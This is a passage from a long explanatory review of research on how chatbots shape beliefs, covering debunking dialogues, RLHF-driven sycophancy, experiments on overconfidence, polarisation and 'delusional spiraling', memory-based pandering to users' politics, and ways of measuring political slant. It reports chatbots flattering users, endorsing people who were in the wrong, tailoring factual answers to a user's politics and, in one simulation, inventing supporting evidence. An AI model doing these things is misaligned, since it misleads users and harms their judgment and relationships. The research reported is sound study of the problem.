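If a conversation improves how someone reasons, the improvement should carry over to claims they never discussed. In the debunking experiments, belief in other conspiracy theories also fell, which seemed to be some evidence of this. But Costello and colleagues found that promoting one theory also increased belief in others. People may therefore take away a general impression, such as "powerful groups do hide things" or "these stories tend to be wrong", without getting better at judging new claims.

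*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people got better at telling real news from fake on their own. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed the items with GPT-4o, which argued for the correct answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

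Participants judged news about 21 percentage points more accurately with the chatbot's help. But when they then judged new items without it, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because they got worse at spotting fakes. They also agreed with the chatbot more often as the weeks went by, and about a quarter came to believe it was teaching them to identify false news.

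This result is stronger evidence that people did not learn than that the chatbot made them worse. The study had no group that did the same task without AI, so boredom or harder items could have caused the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before participants had used the chatbot that day, fell by 6.8 points over the month, which was not statistically significant. That pattern fits tiredness or a temporary habit of relying on the chatbot better than a lasting loss of ability.

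The way the chatbot taught may have mattered. When it asked guiding questions, people tended to be better at detecting fakes afterwards (r = 0.29, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one), but not while they were using it. This may be because people learn more from working out an answer than from hearing it, though it takes longer. But the researchers did not randomly assign the questions, and they looked at many conversational strategies, so some associations would have appeared by chance.

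Attempts to teach reasoning through questions have so far shown little transfer to other topics or tasks. The Stanford Socratic dialogues had little effect on issues that participants had not discussed. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which 14 students in a university research methods course used AI in a Socratic way for a semester. They did not improve on a standard test of critical thinking, and they tended to use the model to confirm their ideas rather than challenge them. A pilot this small and short could easily have missed a modest benefit.

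People who get better at spotting fake news have not necessarily become less partisan, because someone can learn to recognise doctored photographs and still excuse their own party. A more direct test would adapt Michael Thaler's experiment, in which people judged whether a source was truthful after it gave them politically welcome or unwelcome news. Researchers could measure people's bias towards trusting welcome news before they used a chatbot and again some weeks later, on subjects they had never discussed with it. They could then compare the change with that in a group who had not used a chatbot.

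## Do chatbots that agree with their users entrench beliefs?

Most of the chatbots described so far had instructions to change someone's mind. The chatbots people use at home usually have no such instructions, and their answers tend to lean towards what the user already thinks. In Kunda's account, a motivated reasoner needs a justification, and a sycophantic chatbot can supply it. Such a chatbot might also mislead people who have no preferred conclusion.

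The tendency to agree comes partly from training. After training a language model on text, developers usually refine it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that answers matching a user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred in such comparisons.

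*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses mathematically how raters' slight preference for agreement can become a strong tendency in the model. Suppose raters choose the answer that agrees with the user in 55 of 100 comparisons between equally good answers. The reward model will learn to score agreement slightly higher, and a language model that always gave the highest-scoring answer would then agree every time. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering.

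### Private quarrels and political opinions

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers that 11 models and people gave to requests for advice. The models endorsed what the user had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. Some of the requests came from a Reddit forum where users describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

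Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read one reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial products do.

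People who got the sycophantic reply felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined quarrels and by 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. It made no difference whether the reply was warm or neutral in tone, or whether participants thought a person had written it. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more.

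The comparison group in these experiments got a reply that did not take their side. The experiments therefore show that the two kinds of reply had different effects, but not how much of the difference came from agreement making people surer and how much from criticism making them less sure.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 Americans. In the first, 1,083 people discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which was told to validate their views, told to challenge them, or given no special instructions. A control group chatted about owning cats and dogs.

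*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with the control group, the validating chatbot made attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made attitudes less extreme by 2.28 points. The chatbot with no special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to.

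These shifts are small compared with the falls of 12 to 17 points in the experiments on conspiracy theories, but they followed a single brief conversation. Participants preferred the validating chatbots, which they considered unbiased, to the challenging ones, which they considered highly biased. People who would benefit most from being challenged may therefore dismiss a chatbot that challenges them, just as participants resisted ChatGPT after hearing that it favoured the other party.

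### How a perfect reasoner becomes overconfident

Motivated reasoning could explain these results, since people may welcome support for what they want to believe. But Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that no such motive is necessary. They imagine a user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly but wrongly assumes that a chatbot's examples are a fair sample of the world, when the chatbot draws them from the user's hypothesis.

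Write P(h) for the user's confidence in a hypothesis h before the conversation, and P(d | h) for the probability of seeing an example d if h is true. The argument has four steps:

1. The user states a hypothesis, h\*. In the model, someone who is 60% confident in a hypothesis states it 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws an example from that hypothesis, with probability P(d | h\*). Averaged over the hypotheses the user might have stated, the probability of getting example d is Σ P(d | h\*) × P(h\*).
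3. The user applies Bayes' rule as if the example had come from the world. Their new confidence in h is P(d | h) × P(h), divided by Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′), where the sum runs over all the hypotheses they consider possible.
4. Their average confidence after the conversation is the result of step 3 for each example, weighted by the probability of that example from step 2. The sum in step 2 equals the sum that step 3 divides by, so the two cancel. What remains is P(d | h) × P(h), added up over all possible examples. The probabilities of all the examples add up to 1, so the total is P(h), exactly where the user began.

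For example, Omar is 60% sure that his new medicine causes headaches, and asks a chatbot for reports from other patients. If the medicine does cause headaches, 75% of patients' reports will mention them, and if it doesn't, 25% will, so a report that mentions headaches has a likelihood ratio of 3. Among many people who are as sure as Omar, 60% tell the chatbot that the medicine is to blame and 40% tell it that the medicine is harmless. The chatbot picks each person's report as if what they said were true. So 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 55%, of these people read about a headache, and their confidence rises to 82%. The other 45% read a report without one, and their confidence drops to 33%, which leaves the average at 60%.

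An honest chatbot would have picked reports at random. If the medicine were harmless, only 25% of people would then have read about a headache, and average confidence would have fallen to about 45%. With more reports, average confidence would have kept falling towards zero.

The sycophantic chatbot also makes people more certain over time, but of opposite conclusions. Someone who reads about a headache becomes more likely to blame the medicine in their next message, and the chatbot then responds with more reports of headaches. Eventually about 60% of these people will be almost certain that the medicine causes headaches and 40% almost certain that it doesn't, whatever the truth is. They become polarised even though they all started with the same belief and none of them cared which answer was right. Their average belief stays the same, so a check based on the martingale property would not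 detect the problem.

### The number puzzle with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of the 2-4-6 puzzle, in which the hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even. Participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated how likely their guess was to be right. GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence that fitted the rule, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all.

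The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences. If a participant had guessed "goes up by 2", the confirming chatbot might offer 8-10-12, which fits both that guess and the real rule, while the disconfirming chatbot might offer 2-8-14, which rules the guess out. A third chatbot took its sequences from a fixed list of random even numbers. The default chatbot ran the puzzle without instructions about which sequences to choose.

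| Chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Random sequences helped most because many contradicted whatever a participant had guessed. About 70% of the participants who saw them still missed the rule, but on average this group became much less sure of their answers, as they should have.

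More participants dropped out of some groups than others: 16.1% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group. If the people who left were the most confused, the random group's 29.5% discovery rate is too high. But even if a sixth of the group had left without finding the rule, about 25% of the whole group would have found it, still four times the figure for the default chatbot. The comparison between the random and default chatbots was also exploratory. In the comparisons planned in advance, the confirming and disconfirming groups did not differ significantly in how often they found the rule, but the difference in confidence was large.

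The puzzle also makes confirmation look especially harmful. Most people's first guess is narrower than the real rule, so examples that fit the guess can never show that it is wrong. If the real rule had been narrower than the guess, some sequences that fitted the guess would have broken the rule, and testing them could have exposed the mistake. The experiment also had no group that tried the puzzle without a chatbot, so it shows that the default chatbot was worse than random examples, but not that it was worse than having no chatbot.

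### How beliefs spiral

Journalists and support groups have described people who became convinced of wild ideas after weeks of talking to a chatbot. One was Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases, but nobody knows how many of these people would have developed delusions without a chatbot.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2026) simulates how a chatbot that agrees with its user could entrench the beliefs of someone who reasons perfectly. The simulated user starts out 50% confident in a claim, such as that vaccines are safe. In each round, she voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her confidence in it. The chatbot then sees two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.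 An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, and may make something up.

In this set-up, each report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so a user needs 12 more misleading reports than accurate ones to become 99% sure of the false answer. With an impartial chatbot, that almost never happened in 100 rounds. With a chatbot that was sycophantic in every round, it happened to half of the 10,000 simulated users, because the reports simply matched the side each user happened to take at the start. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in one round out of ten made this outcome significantly more common than an impartial one did.

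Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth reduced the problem but did not remove it. Each of the two pieces of evidence has a 40% chance of being misleading, so an impartial chatbot reports something misleading 40% of the time. But when the user voices the false view, a truthful sycophant can support it whenever at least one piece is misleading, which happens 1 − 0.6², or 64%, of the time. A user who has begun to lean the wrong way will therefore mostly hear facts that are true but push her further towards the false view. Costello and colleagues found the same weakness in real conversations about conspiracy theories.

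Chandra and colleagues then gave the user an accurate account of how the chatbot worked, leaving her to infer how often it was sycophantic. She spiralled much less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot, unless the sycophancy was so frequent that she could detect it. She had the most trouble detecting flattery that was truthful. Mathematically, a perfect reasoner who starts at 50% can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one in 99 conversations, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. The high rates in the simulations therefore come mainly from users who assume the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues reply that with a billion users, even a rate of 0.1% would affect a million people.

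The simulated user also has no other source of information, such as a friend, a doctor or a newspaper, that could interrupt the spiral. The model shows that sycophancy alone can mislead a careful person who relies on one chatbot, but it doesn't show how often this happens to real users.

### When a sycophantic adviser narrows the gap

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, looked for this kind of entrenchment across 30 decisions and found the opposite. They took the decisions from an existing collection so they could not pick ones likely to give a particular result. Some decisions had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill, while others depended on people's values, such as how much money to share with a stranger.

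Each of the 1,510 American participants faced ten of the decisions. They first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger "a substantial amount". For about a third of the decisions, they then made their final choice without any conversation. For another third, they discussed the decision for about three minutes before choosing, with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and designed to resemble ChatGPT. For the rest, the chatbot also had instructions to help them feel confident in their leaning.

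The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it flattered and agreed with users in all 30 tasks. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, when they would be expected to move apart if they took what it said at face value. Without a conversation, the two groups' final choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, with each group contributing about half of the reduction. The estimate pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, and only one task showed even marginally significant evidence that people had moved apart.

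Few specialists had expected this. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked them to suppose that the chatbot was sycophantic. Of them, 82.3% predicted that it would polarise people.

Part of the convergence may be an artefact. Three tasks offered only two options, so anyone whose choice became more random could only move towards the other side. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with people's confidence in each option, the estimated convergence fell to 0.13 standard deviations. The comparison group also had no conversation, so some of the effect could come from having three more minutes to think, but people who chatted for longer did not converge more. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot also made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate, which neither randomness nor a simple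 pull towards the middle would explain.

The extra agreement from a sycophantic chatbot still cancelled the benefit of talking to a chatbot, though it did not drive people further apart. The chatbot instructed to build confidence raised supporting considerations 77% of the time and left the gap about as wide as it was without a conversation.

### What could reconcile these results

The experiments differ in what the chatbot did and what researchers compared it with. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that researchers have used "sycophancy" for things as different as accepting a factual error, endorsing someone's behaviour and supporting a political view.

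| Experiment | Chatbot | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues, politics | Told to validate | Chat about pets | More extreme and more certain |
| Rathje and colleagues, politics | Default | Chat about pets | No significant rise in extremity |
| Cheng and colleagues, real quarrels | As agreeable as commercial products | Chatbot that did not take their side | More convinced of being right |
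| Batista and Griffiths, number puzzle | Default | Random examples | Fewer found the rule, and confidence was higher |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, decisions | Similar to ChatGPT | No conversation | Opposite leanings converged |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, decisions | Told to build confidence | No conversation | No significant change |

Much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from their different comparison groups. In the two studies that compared a default chatbot with an irrelevant conversation or no conversation, the chatbot did not make people's views significantly more extreme or more polarised. It did worse in the studies that compared it with something more challenging. A sycophantic chatbot can be better than no advice and still much worse than an impartial adviser.

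Political opinions may also be easier to entrench than decisions. Few of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks involved beliefs tied to party identity, and they accept that sycophancy may do more harm when identity is involved. But the subject alone does not explain the difference between the studies, because the default chatbot in Rathje and colleagues' experiment discussed gun control, where identity matters, and did not make users' views significantly more extreme.

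The information a chatbot can provide is probably more important. Even a chatbot that flatters its users can teach someone a great deal about working out a tax bill, because it can explain the method. But when someone describes a quarrel, the chatbot has only the user's side of what happened, so it has little information with which to challenge that account.

Several results suggest that information changes beliefs more than praise does. The last experiment in Rathje and colleagues' *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, which had 1,183 participants according to Hedrih (2026), compared chatbots that supplied facts with chatbots that only validated or disagreed. Agreeable chatbots left people with more extreme attitudes than disagreeable ones only when both supplied facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.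 *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, an experiment on ranked-choice voting, found that slanted information affected attitudes strongly and a flattering tone affected them less. In the number puzzle, 11.8% of people found the rule with a chatbot told to praise them enthusiastically, no worse than with the default chatbot. In Conlon and Schwardmann's conversations, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did.

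People may also take into account that an adviser usually agrees with them. For example, a chatbot might agree with users 90% of the time when they are right and 60% of the time when they are wrong. Leila is 70% sure that a claim is true and Jon is 70% sure that it is false, so their confidence in the claim starts 40 points apart. The claim is true. If both know these rates, the chatbot's agreement multiplies the odds they give their own view by only 1.5 (0.9/0.6), while its disagreement divides them by 4 (0.4/0.1). On average, Leila's confidence in the claim rises to 74% and Jon's to 39%. The gap narrows to 35 points, even though the chatbot usually agrees with both of them.

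If Leila and Jon instead wrongly assume that the chatbot would agree with a mistaken user only 10% of the time, its agreement multiplies the odds by 9. Leila's average confidence rises to 88%, Jon's rises only to about 34%, and the gap widens to more than 50 points. The same chatbot can therefore move people's beliefs closer together or further apart, depending on whether they expect it to be sycophantic.

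Conlon and Schwardmann propose a model of this kind. It explains why their more sycophantic chatbot, which agreed more than people were used to, produced less convergence. It also fits their finding that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, though frequent users may differ in other ways. The evidence is indirect, because nobody asked participants how much agreement they expected. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, participants who saw validating chatbots as unbiased seem to have made little allowance for the chatbots' tendency to agree.

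Whether companies will make their chatbots more sycophantic depends partly on what users want. Both Cheng and Rathje found that people preferred agreeable chatbots to critical ones. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants compared an agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one, and rated the more agreeable one slightly less useful, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale. People may already get about as much agreement as they like. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, every one gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but this imbalance had shown no significant trend since 2024.

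### Chatbots that remember who is asking

In these experiments, people revealed their views to the chatbot during the conversation. Commercial chatbots can also adapt their answers using past conversations, as ChatGPT does with its memory feature. Someone who asks a carefully neutral question may therefore still get an answer shaped by opinions they expressed months ago.

Princeton researchers in the Algorithms+Elections Project tested this on real accounts in the four days up to the US midterm elections (*What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension asked each person's ChatGPT the same election questions, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models then rated how far each answer favoured either party, and were not told which answers had used memory.

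With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own side. This moved the information that Democrats and Republicans got further apart, by roughly 0.2 standard deviations if the shift was similar on both sides. A lean that is the same for every user would not do this. The shift came mostly from what the answers emphasised, not from their tone or sources. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, both times with memory on. In one of these cases, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a balanced answer with memory off and a recommendation to vote for the Democrat with it on.

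The design is strong because it compares answers given to the same person, and any constant lean in the rating models should largely cancel out. But the results are preliminary, the average shift is small, and the researchers measured the answers, not what users believed after reading them.

A second audit, which used simulated people instead of real ones, found much larger adjustments. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a language model play five characters, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive. Without stating their ideology, the characters discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The chatbots moved towards the character's original view in 60–90% of conversations. They also recommended different news outlets to different characters.

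The 60–90% figure does not measure how often chatbots pander in ordinary conversations. The researchers told the characters to win the chatbot over, and to end the conversation when they judged that they had succeeded or never would. Agreeing with the characters was also not always pandering, because some of their views were well supported, such as the liberal characters' belief that US elections are secure.

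ChatGPT's answers to some factual questions also varied with the character's politics. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 election, it plainly denied this to centrist and liberal characters more than 85% of the time, but to the most conservative character only 60–70% of the time. The remaining answers often acknowledged "concerns" before explaining that investigations had found no evidence. On whether vaccines do more harm than good, it gave every character the same plain "no", and its explanation of global warming hardly varied either. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that the chatbots adjust their answers where they can hedge without spreading obvious misinformation.

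Smaller pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. Agência FAPESP's *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (2026) reports a study in which all 21 models changed their language to suit the user's politics. Researchers at Penn State followed 38 people who used a chatbot in daily life for two weeks, and found that context from their conversations made four of five models more agreeable. More context may not always have this effect. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models and found that whether personal information made a model less independent depended on the role the model was playing.

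Personalisation makes it harder for users to protect themselves. If people avoid being misled by allowing for a chatbot's bias, they need to know roughly how large that bias is, and nobody could notice a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in a single answer. To detect it, they would have to ask the same question repeatedly with memory on and off, as the Princeton researchers did. Even with memory off, a chatbot can often still access clues about the user, namely their full name and approximate location.

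## Do language models reproduce the biases of their training?

ChatGPT adapts less to the person asking when its memory is off, but its answers may still lean in one political direction for everybody. A chatbot that helps people question their beliefs could then add its own bias, and users who see only its answers would have trouble noticing.

### Where a slant can come from

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and a slant can enter at any of them, starting with the choice of training text. A language model learns to predict what comes next in that text, so if essays for abolishing the US electoral college outnumber essays against it by three to one, the model will tend to produce arguments for abolition, even if nobody at the company wanted that. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), a *Washington Post* investigation, quotes the researcher Ceren Budak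 as saying that training data tends to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic people.

The people who compare pairs of answers during later training can also add a slant. A slight political preference among these raters could grow into a strong tendency in the model, just as their preference for agreement can. This could happen even if the raters aren't partisan, since they might like gentle, inclusive wording that is more common on one political side.

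Developers also write rules for how a model should behave and train it to follow them. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists "character traits" that the company has used in training since early 2024. One is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. After training, the system prompt and the pages the model finds when it searches the web can still change its answers.

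The answers alone do not reveal which stage is responsible. To find out, an experimenter has to change one stage and keep the others the same:

| Possible source | An experiment that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Text collection | Train two models in the same way on different text, and test both before any further training |
| Raters | Refine two copies of one model, using comparisons by Democrats for one and by Republicans for the other |
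| Written rules | Refine two copies of one model, with and without the rules about politics |
| System prompt | Ask a finished model the same questions with and without the prompt |
| Web search | Turn search off, or give each model the same documents |

Outsiders can run the last two experiments fairly cheaply, but the others require access to a model's training. Researchers who have compared models before and after fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) have generally found a stronger liberal lean afterwards, so the text used in the initial training is probably not the only cause. Mind Matters (2024) describes experiments in which the researcher David Rozado used modest computing power and a small amount of slanted data to move a model's political answers to a chosen position. These experiments show that fine-tuning can change a model's politics, but not that it explains the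 slant of any particular commercial chatbot.

A model's pattern of answers can suggest what caused its bias. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Grok leaned left on many subjects but took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, which matched Elon Musk's public stance. The article infers that someone deliberately intervened. That is plausible, but an experiment that removed the suspected rule or training data would be much better evidence.

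### Three ways to measure it

The oldest method is to give a model a political questionnaire written for people. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes testing seven chatbots this way. Apart from Grok, the chatbots had not changed much as politics in Washington shifted. Questionnaires are easy to repeat, but few people ask a chatbot to tick "strongly agree", and the option it picks may not predict what it would write in an ordinary answer.

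*Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 Americans compare anonymised answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. The agreement between parties matters because if only Republicans had seen a left-wing slant, their own views might have explained it. The perceived slant varied by question, and according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30.

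A third method uses paired prompts, which ask for the same kind of help with opposing political positions. A tester might request a persuasive essay for the Republican health policy and another for the Democratic one, then compare their quality. Anthropic tested models on 1,350 such pairs and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade the responses. Models scored high on even-handedness if they helped both sides with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

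OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models on about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, or amplifying the user's anger. The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Neutral questions produced little bias and charged liberal questions produced the most, which suggests that the test partly measures sycophancy towards angry users.

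In June 2026, Schaul reused questions from the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall but limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter recorded whether the answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones in a single answer. The Decoder reports left-only figures of 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini presented both sides in the other 93% of its answers. The right-wing site Gab describes its model Arya as built on conservative principles, but Arya leaned left far more often than right.

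Two tests from October 2026 had different results. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports an analysis of just over 148,000 texts that six models wrote about 107 Swedish political issues. The texts included analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. Five models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, and GPT's texts were mostly neutral. Grok differed significantly on migration, crime and gender.

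In the other test, the design studio Convovo told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US races without hedging (Bot Mutiny, *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds*, 2026). GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92%.

### Why the methods disagree

These tests do not all measure the same thing. A chatbot could write equally good essays for and against government health insurance, but answer "yes" when asked whether the United States should adopt it. It would get a perfect score on paired prompts, while the *Post*'s test would record a left-leaning answer. Both results would be correct, because paired prompts measure how the chatbot helps people who have already chosen a side, and the *Post*'s test measures what it tells people who have not.

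An Anthropic spokesperson objected that Claude usually has more room for context than the 30 words the *Post* allowed. But Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words almost every time, so the limit did not force models to choose one. It probably showed which argument each model prioritises when it cannot include everything.

Telling a model to name a candidate can make a small preference look large. A model that rated the Democrat 51 and the Republican 49 in every race would choose the Democrat every time. The 97% figure therefore measures how consistently GPT chose Democrats, but not how strongly its normal answers would favour them. The models' choices did not simply follow local opinion, since GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

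Web search may explain part of that split. Bot Mutiny reports that Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and posts on X in 41%. OpenAI objected that the developer interface Convovo used does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Algorithms+Elections Project makes the same objection to most audits, because consumer chatbots have their own system prompts, search tools and memory. Its field audit avoided this problem by testing people's real accounts.

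The political centre also varies between countries. Arguments for publicly funded health care would sound left-wing to many Americans but unremarkable to most Swedes. A model trained largely on American text could therefore be left-leaning by American standards and centrist by Swedish ones.

Language models used to judge political bias can be biased themselves. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), models classifying news articles often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A model that makes these errors could rate a neutral chatbot as left-wing.

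Anthropic checked its judge against GPT-5, which agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other 85% of the time in a similar task. But two models can agree because they share a bias. They can also apply the same instructions differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that the two judges differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded neutral but did not do what the user asked.

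OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, compared with the *Post*'s 80%. One reason for the gap is that OpenAI's estimate covers every response, and most have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If the same share of ChatGPT's responses were political, at most about 0.17% of those would show bias. That is still far below 80%, so most of the difference must come from what people ask and what each test counts as bias. The *Post*'s test counts a one-sided 30-word answer to a contested question as slanted, but ordinary users may seldom ask such questions or receive such short answers.

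The findings are most consistent for Gemini and OpenAI's models. American users in 2025 and a reporter in 2026 both found Gemini the most balanced and OpenAI's models the most slanted, although the two tests used the same questions. The findings for Grok are much less consistent. Grok scored well on paired prompts, leaned left in the *Post*'s test and overwhelmingly chose Republicans in Convovo's. The three tests used different versions of Grok, so its leanings may have changed between them.

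### When the evidence favours one side

Chatbots sometimes appear slanted because they are accurate. Suppose two parties disagree about ten factual claims, and the evidence supports the left-wing party on seven and the right-wing party on three. A perfectly accurate chatbot would side with the left more than twice as often as with the right. To side with each party five times, it would have to get at least two claims wrong.

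The evidence can contradict claims from either side. In the experiment on warnings about ChatGPT's bias, the economists' consensus contradicted both the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves and the claim that rent control makes housing more affordable. A better test of slant on factual questions is to count a chatbot's mistakes and see which side they favour. A chatbot that makes ten mistakes is slanted if nine of them favour the left, but only inaccurate if five favour each side.

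The Decoder argues that some right-leaning positions in the *Post*'s test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so demanding a conservative answer would sometimes mean distorting facts. This may explain a few of the results, but not most. Hall told Schaul that most political questions require people to add their values to the facts. Evidence can show how the electoral college has affected past elections, but whether to abolish it also depends on how much weight someone gives to states as well as individual voters, so GPT-5.5 could not have endorsed abolition on the evidence alone.

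Balance is not always the right standard for questions of value either. In the *Post*'s test, only Gemini offered an argument for using the US military to conquer territory for its resources. Some people would call that neutral, and others would say it lends respectability to a position that deserves none. Even a policy of presenting both sides involves a political judgment, because the developer has to decide which questions are open to debate.

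### Do models reason in a motivated way?

A model can favour one side's conclusions without engaging in motivated reasoning, just as a person who has read only left-wing newspapers may lean left without wanting any particular conclusion to be true. Its behaviour would resemble motivated reasoning if it weighed evidence differently depending on which side the evidence helped.

Researchers have tested for these biases by giving models a persona, usually by instructing them to answer as a certain kind of person. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), models scored 33% lower on average on reasoning problems when playing a physically disabled person than when playing an able-bodied one. The lower scores reflected a stereotype about ability rather than motivated reasoning. But *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dash and colleagues found that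 persona traits such as political affiliation can bias models in ways similar to human motivated reasoning.

The similarity is hard to interpret. A model told to answer as a committed Republican may judge studies unfairly because it predicts that such a person would, in which case it is following its instructions well. It may also have learned the pattern from descriptions of famous psychology experiments, including findings that later replications did not support. One useful check would be to tell the model to drop the persona and then ask it for an accurate assessment. If the bias disappeared, it would look more like role-play than a lasting change in how the model weighs evidence.

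Pate and colleagues left out the personas and tested whether motives given in the instructions would affect models as they affect people. They used ten models from five companies to repeat four political experiments originally run with 8,558 people. In one of the original experiments, telling people that they would later have to justify their party affiliation made them agree more with their party about an energy law. The models received the same information and instructions, then rated their support for the policies.

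The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare how the experimental conditions ranked for people and for each model. Tau is 1 when the two rankings are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. No model showed a strong positive correlation with people in any experiment. Of the 22 correlations the researchers could calculate, only three were significantly positive, and the highest was 0.53. They could not calculate the other 18 because models had failed to answer too often.

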